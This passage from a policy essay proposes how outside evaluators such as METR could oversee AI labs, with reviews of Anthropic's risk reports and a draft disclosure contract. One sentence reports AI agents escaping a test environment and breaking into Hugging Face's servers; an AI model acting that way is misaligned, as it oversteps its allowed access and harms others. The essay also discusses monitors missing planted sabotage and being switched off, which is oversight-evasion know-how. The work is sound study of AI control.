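- evaluation engineers, who build the simulated offices and computer networks in which a model acts, and run each test often enough to catch behavior that occurs once in a thousand tries;
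- researchers who have trained large models themselves, and so know what records a training run leaves behind and which explanations are implausible;
- statisticians, who check whether the lab's numbers support its conclusions;
- security specialists, because an overseer with access to models and trade secrets would be an attractive target for thieves;
- case managers like the Board's, who remember what the lab said about the same system a year ago and can turn a researcher's suspicion into a precise question;
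- lawyers and an editor, who work out how much of a finding the overseer can publish and explain it to people outside the field.

Statisticians would be useful to an overseer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has already found mistakes of the kind they look for. In May 2026, it reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" (METR, 2026). Anthropic was using the survey as evidence that its model couldn't automate research, but METR thought the sample was too small to show much even without the error.

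The Board's secretariat would need many more technical people before it could review a lab. They would be expensive, because the labs want to hire them too.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times. Its October 20, 2026 review is a good test of what competent outsiders can learn from documents alone.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment of whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. More than 60 pages concern misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also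 includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review hardly counts as outside scrutiny.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They had only the internal version of the report, so they could criticize Anthropic's experiments but not repeat them. They described their review as relatively lightweight.

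Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk.

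Agreement on those grounds lasts only until the lab builds a more capable model. If the reviewers had trusted the safeguards, they could have checked next time whether they were still working. Because they didn't, an overseer would have to review the whole question again with each major model.

Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR had seen only the public version, it would have judged the monitoring too favorably, as a public reader would.

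Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions. The veto was still a serious weakness, because if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have heard of the review.

### Reviews with more access

METR had seen more on other occasions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview its staff. For another review in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions, slightly more than the Board asked in an average case in 2022.

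The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can still require some redactions.

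Two reports followed on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on performance, computing and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they still didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

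They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. Their main benchmark gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. With a range that wide, whoever chooses the method can largely choose the reported figure, so an overseer needs staff who can redo the analysis.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't redo the assessment. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence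 had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

The private version of the risk report again differed from the public one. Publicly, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Like Facebook's "small number of decisions", the public wording was defensible but gave readers a less accurate picture than the company had.

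| METR's review | What METR saw beyond the public text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| May 2026, automated research | Some non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Best guess was that the risk was low; not confident that the methods would detect a higher one |
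| November 2026, automated research | Internal report and data, about 15 interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

The last row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second of the two November reports.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all four times. Anthropic may have been right, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) gives reasons for suspicion. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.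 Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

The last of these objections is the most serious. The social ties are hard to avoid when so few people have the skills, and METR's published findings are harsher than one would expect from a captive reviewer. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. That is a good reason to doubt that METR could supervise the whole company, but the 11-week inquiry took only about half a year of one person's time. At that rate, six researchers could complete ten such inquiries a year.

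### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees think they can speak freely. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

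The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three researchers said in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open discussion of safety inside OpenAI, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

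Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Either way, other employees now know that a colleague says he lost his job over his dealings with METR, and some will presumably be more careful about what they tell the evaluator.

The Board's arrangement mostly avoids this problem because its questions go to a team at Meta whose job is to answer them. No engineer has to decide alone what to disclose, but the Board also hears little that the company hasn't approved. An overseer that interviews employees needs clearer protection for them. The lab could agree in writing which employees may talk to the overseer without a manager in the room, and about what. It could promise not to discipline anyone for disclosing information in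 good faith through the overseer's secure channel, and to notify an outside referee before dismissing anyone who had recently used it. The lab could still punish leaks to anyone else.

### A draft procedure

Under the following procedure, a lab and its overseer would sign a contract with eight parts. The figures are suggestions, and the cost estimates are rough.

1. **Guaranteed staff budget.** The lab pays four years of costs into a trust at the start and another year's costs each January. This would spare the overseer a one-year extension like the Board's in 2026. Forty employees at $500,000 each, including overheads, plus $10 million for computing, would come to $30 million a year. The lab would therefore have to put up $120 million at the start. The overseer should pay for computing itself, because if it has to ask the lab for tokens, the lab can say no and may also work out what it is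 testing.

2. **Items due without asking.** Before any major model goes into wide internal use or on sale, the lab hands over its unredacted risk assessment, all results from dangerous-capability tests (including abandoned ones), a list of incidents and a list of models in internal use. It also gives the overseer access to the new model, with and without safeguards. Meta's duty to supply certain facts in every case has worked reasonably well, but the facts concern one post at a time. Most of the lab's documents should exist already, so the main cost is the added security risk from letting outsiders use an unreleased model.

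3. **A duty to volunteer material facts.** A fact is material if a reasonable reviewer would want to know it before accepting the lab's claim. An executive signs a statement every quarter that the lab has searched for such facts and disclosed them. Without this duty, Facebook could leave cross-check out of its referral of the Trump case. The search matters as much as the signature, because a lab may not know what it has. Anthropic found the transcripts that revealed its fourth cybersecurity incident only while it was assembling records for METR. The lab would spend a good deal on lawyers, who might bury the overseer in paper to be safe, so each disclosure should begin with a one-page summary.

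4. **Deadlines.** The lab has five working days to supply an existing document and 20 to produce a new analysis. If an analysis would take longer, it can offer a cheaper substitute. Meta's answers still arrived late after it had agreed on deadlines with the Board, so the contract would let the overseer publish its verdict on time and list what was missing. If each of 60 questions took ten hours, the lab would spend 600 hours, or about a third of one employee's year. Urgent questions would sometimes pull engineers away from a product launch.

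5. **Written reasons for refusal.** For each declined question, the lab names the ground, the person who decided, and anything it can offer instead. It must also state whether the information exists, which the Board couldn't establish when it asked about penalties for cross-checked users. In the Trump case, nobody could match Facebook's grounds to its refusals. Filling in the form would take about an hour. The greater cost is that a false reason would be on record with somebody's name on it.

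6. **A confidential route.** Commercial secrecy isn't a ground for refusal. Named members of the overseer's staff read sensitive material on the lab's own equipment, and the lab can redact facts from the published report but can't change the conclusions or how confident the overseer is in them. Meta took almost five months to give the Board even an anonymous list of cross-checked accounts, and a route agreed in advance would have saved much of that time. Labs have accepted parts of this already. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. To stop redactions from becoming permanent, each should lapse after a year unless the lab renews it with reasons. The risk to the lab is a leak, or a reviewer who later joins a competitor, so staff should accept a waiting period before taking such a job.

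7. **An outside referee.** When the overseer challenges a refusal or a redaction, a retired judge and a technical expert read the material and decide within ten working days. The lab and the overseer choose them together for a fixed term, and the contract makes their decisions binding. Meta judges its own objections to the Board's questions, and that is the feature of its bylaws that a lab should most avoid copying. The fees would be small. But the lab would lose the last word on what outsiders see, and most executives would probably find this harder to accept than the $120 million.

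8. **A published log.** Twice a year the overseer lists every question by subject, with the outcome, the ground for any refusal, the number of days taken and any later correction. Unlike the Board's totals, the log would mark the most important questions, and the contract would make it harder to drop. It would embarrass the lab at times, and rivals could learn something from the subjects of the questions.

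### An invented log

In this made-up example, an overseer is reviewing a lab's claim that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to sabotage safety research. The overseer has 60 questions for the lab. Before sending them, it gives the referee a sealed list of the 12 it considers decisive, so that the lab can't tell which ones they are. The contract limits decisive questions to one in five.

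| Invented log | Asked | Answered in full | In part | Lab has no data | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive questions | 12 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 42% |
| Other questions | 48 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| All questions | 60 | 45 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 12% |

If the overseer published only the last row, the lab could point out that it had declined just 12% of the questions. But it declined 42% of the decisive ones:

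- how often the monitor missed sabotage that testers had planted;
- the transcripts of the ten worst misses;
- how much internal use of the model went unmonitored;
- whether any team had switched the monitor off;
- what the lab's lawyers knew about an earlier failure.

The lab calls the questions about unmonitored use and switching off irrelevant. It claims legal privilege for the one about its lawyers, and says the miss rate and the transcripts are too dangerous to share even confidentially, because they would show how to get past the monitor. The referee finds the first two questions relevant. It lets the lab withhold the transcripts but orders it to disclose the miss rate, since nobody could learn how to evade the monitor from a percentage. Once the lab complies, it has declined two of the 12 decisive questions (17%) and four of all 60 (7%). The log should include the figures from before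 and after the referee's decisions, because a lab that refuses everything until someone overrules it wastes time the overseer may not have.

With only 12 decisive questions, a single further refusal would raise the rate from 17% to 25%.

### Objections that remain

The procedure depends on a lab signing the contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points to a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and recognizes that evaluators shouldn't depend on the lab financially or operationally. But a pledge to work with evaluators doesn't commit a company to accept a referee's orders. Making the duties permanent would require a law, because a lab that did accept such orders could leave when the contract ended, though it couldn't take back the four years of money.

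A lab that knows the log counts refusals also has a reason to answer an awkward question with 30 vague pages instead of refusing. The overseer decides whether that counts as a full answer, so its staff must be skilled enough to notice what is missing, and the referee must be willing to hear complaints about incomplete answers.

The overseer also cannot stop a release. If the lab launches a model while 20 questions are outstanding, the procedure only produces a public record of that. Letting the overseer delay a launch would give the lab a much stronger reason not to refuse questions, but it would also give a small private body power over a large company's main product and increase the lab's incentive to influence the overseer's staff.

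Access also can't make up for weak science. METR's reviewers read the internal misalignment report and were still unsure whether the methods would detect a higher risk. If nobody yet knows how to test for a certain kind of misalignment, a lab can answer all 60 questions fully and honestly without the overseer learning whether the model is safe.
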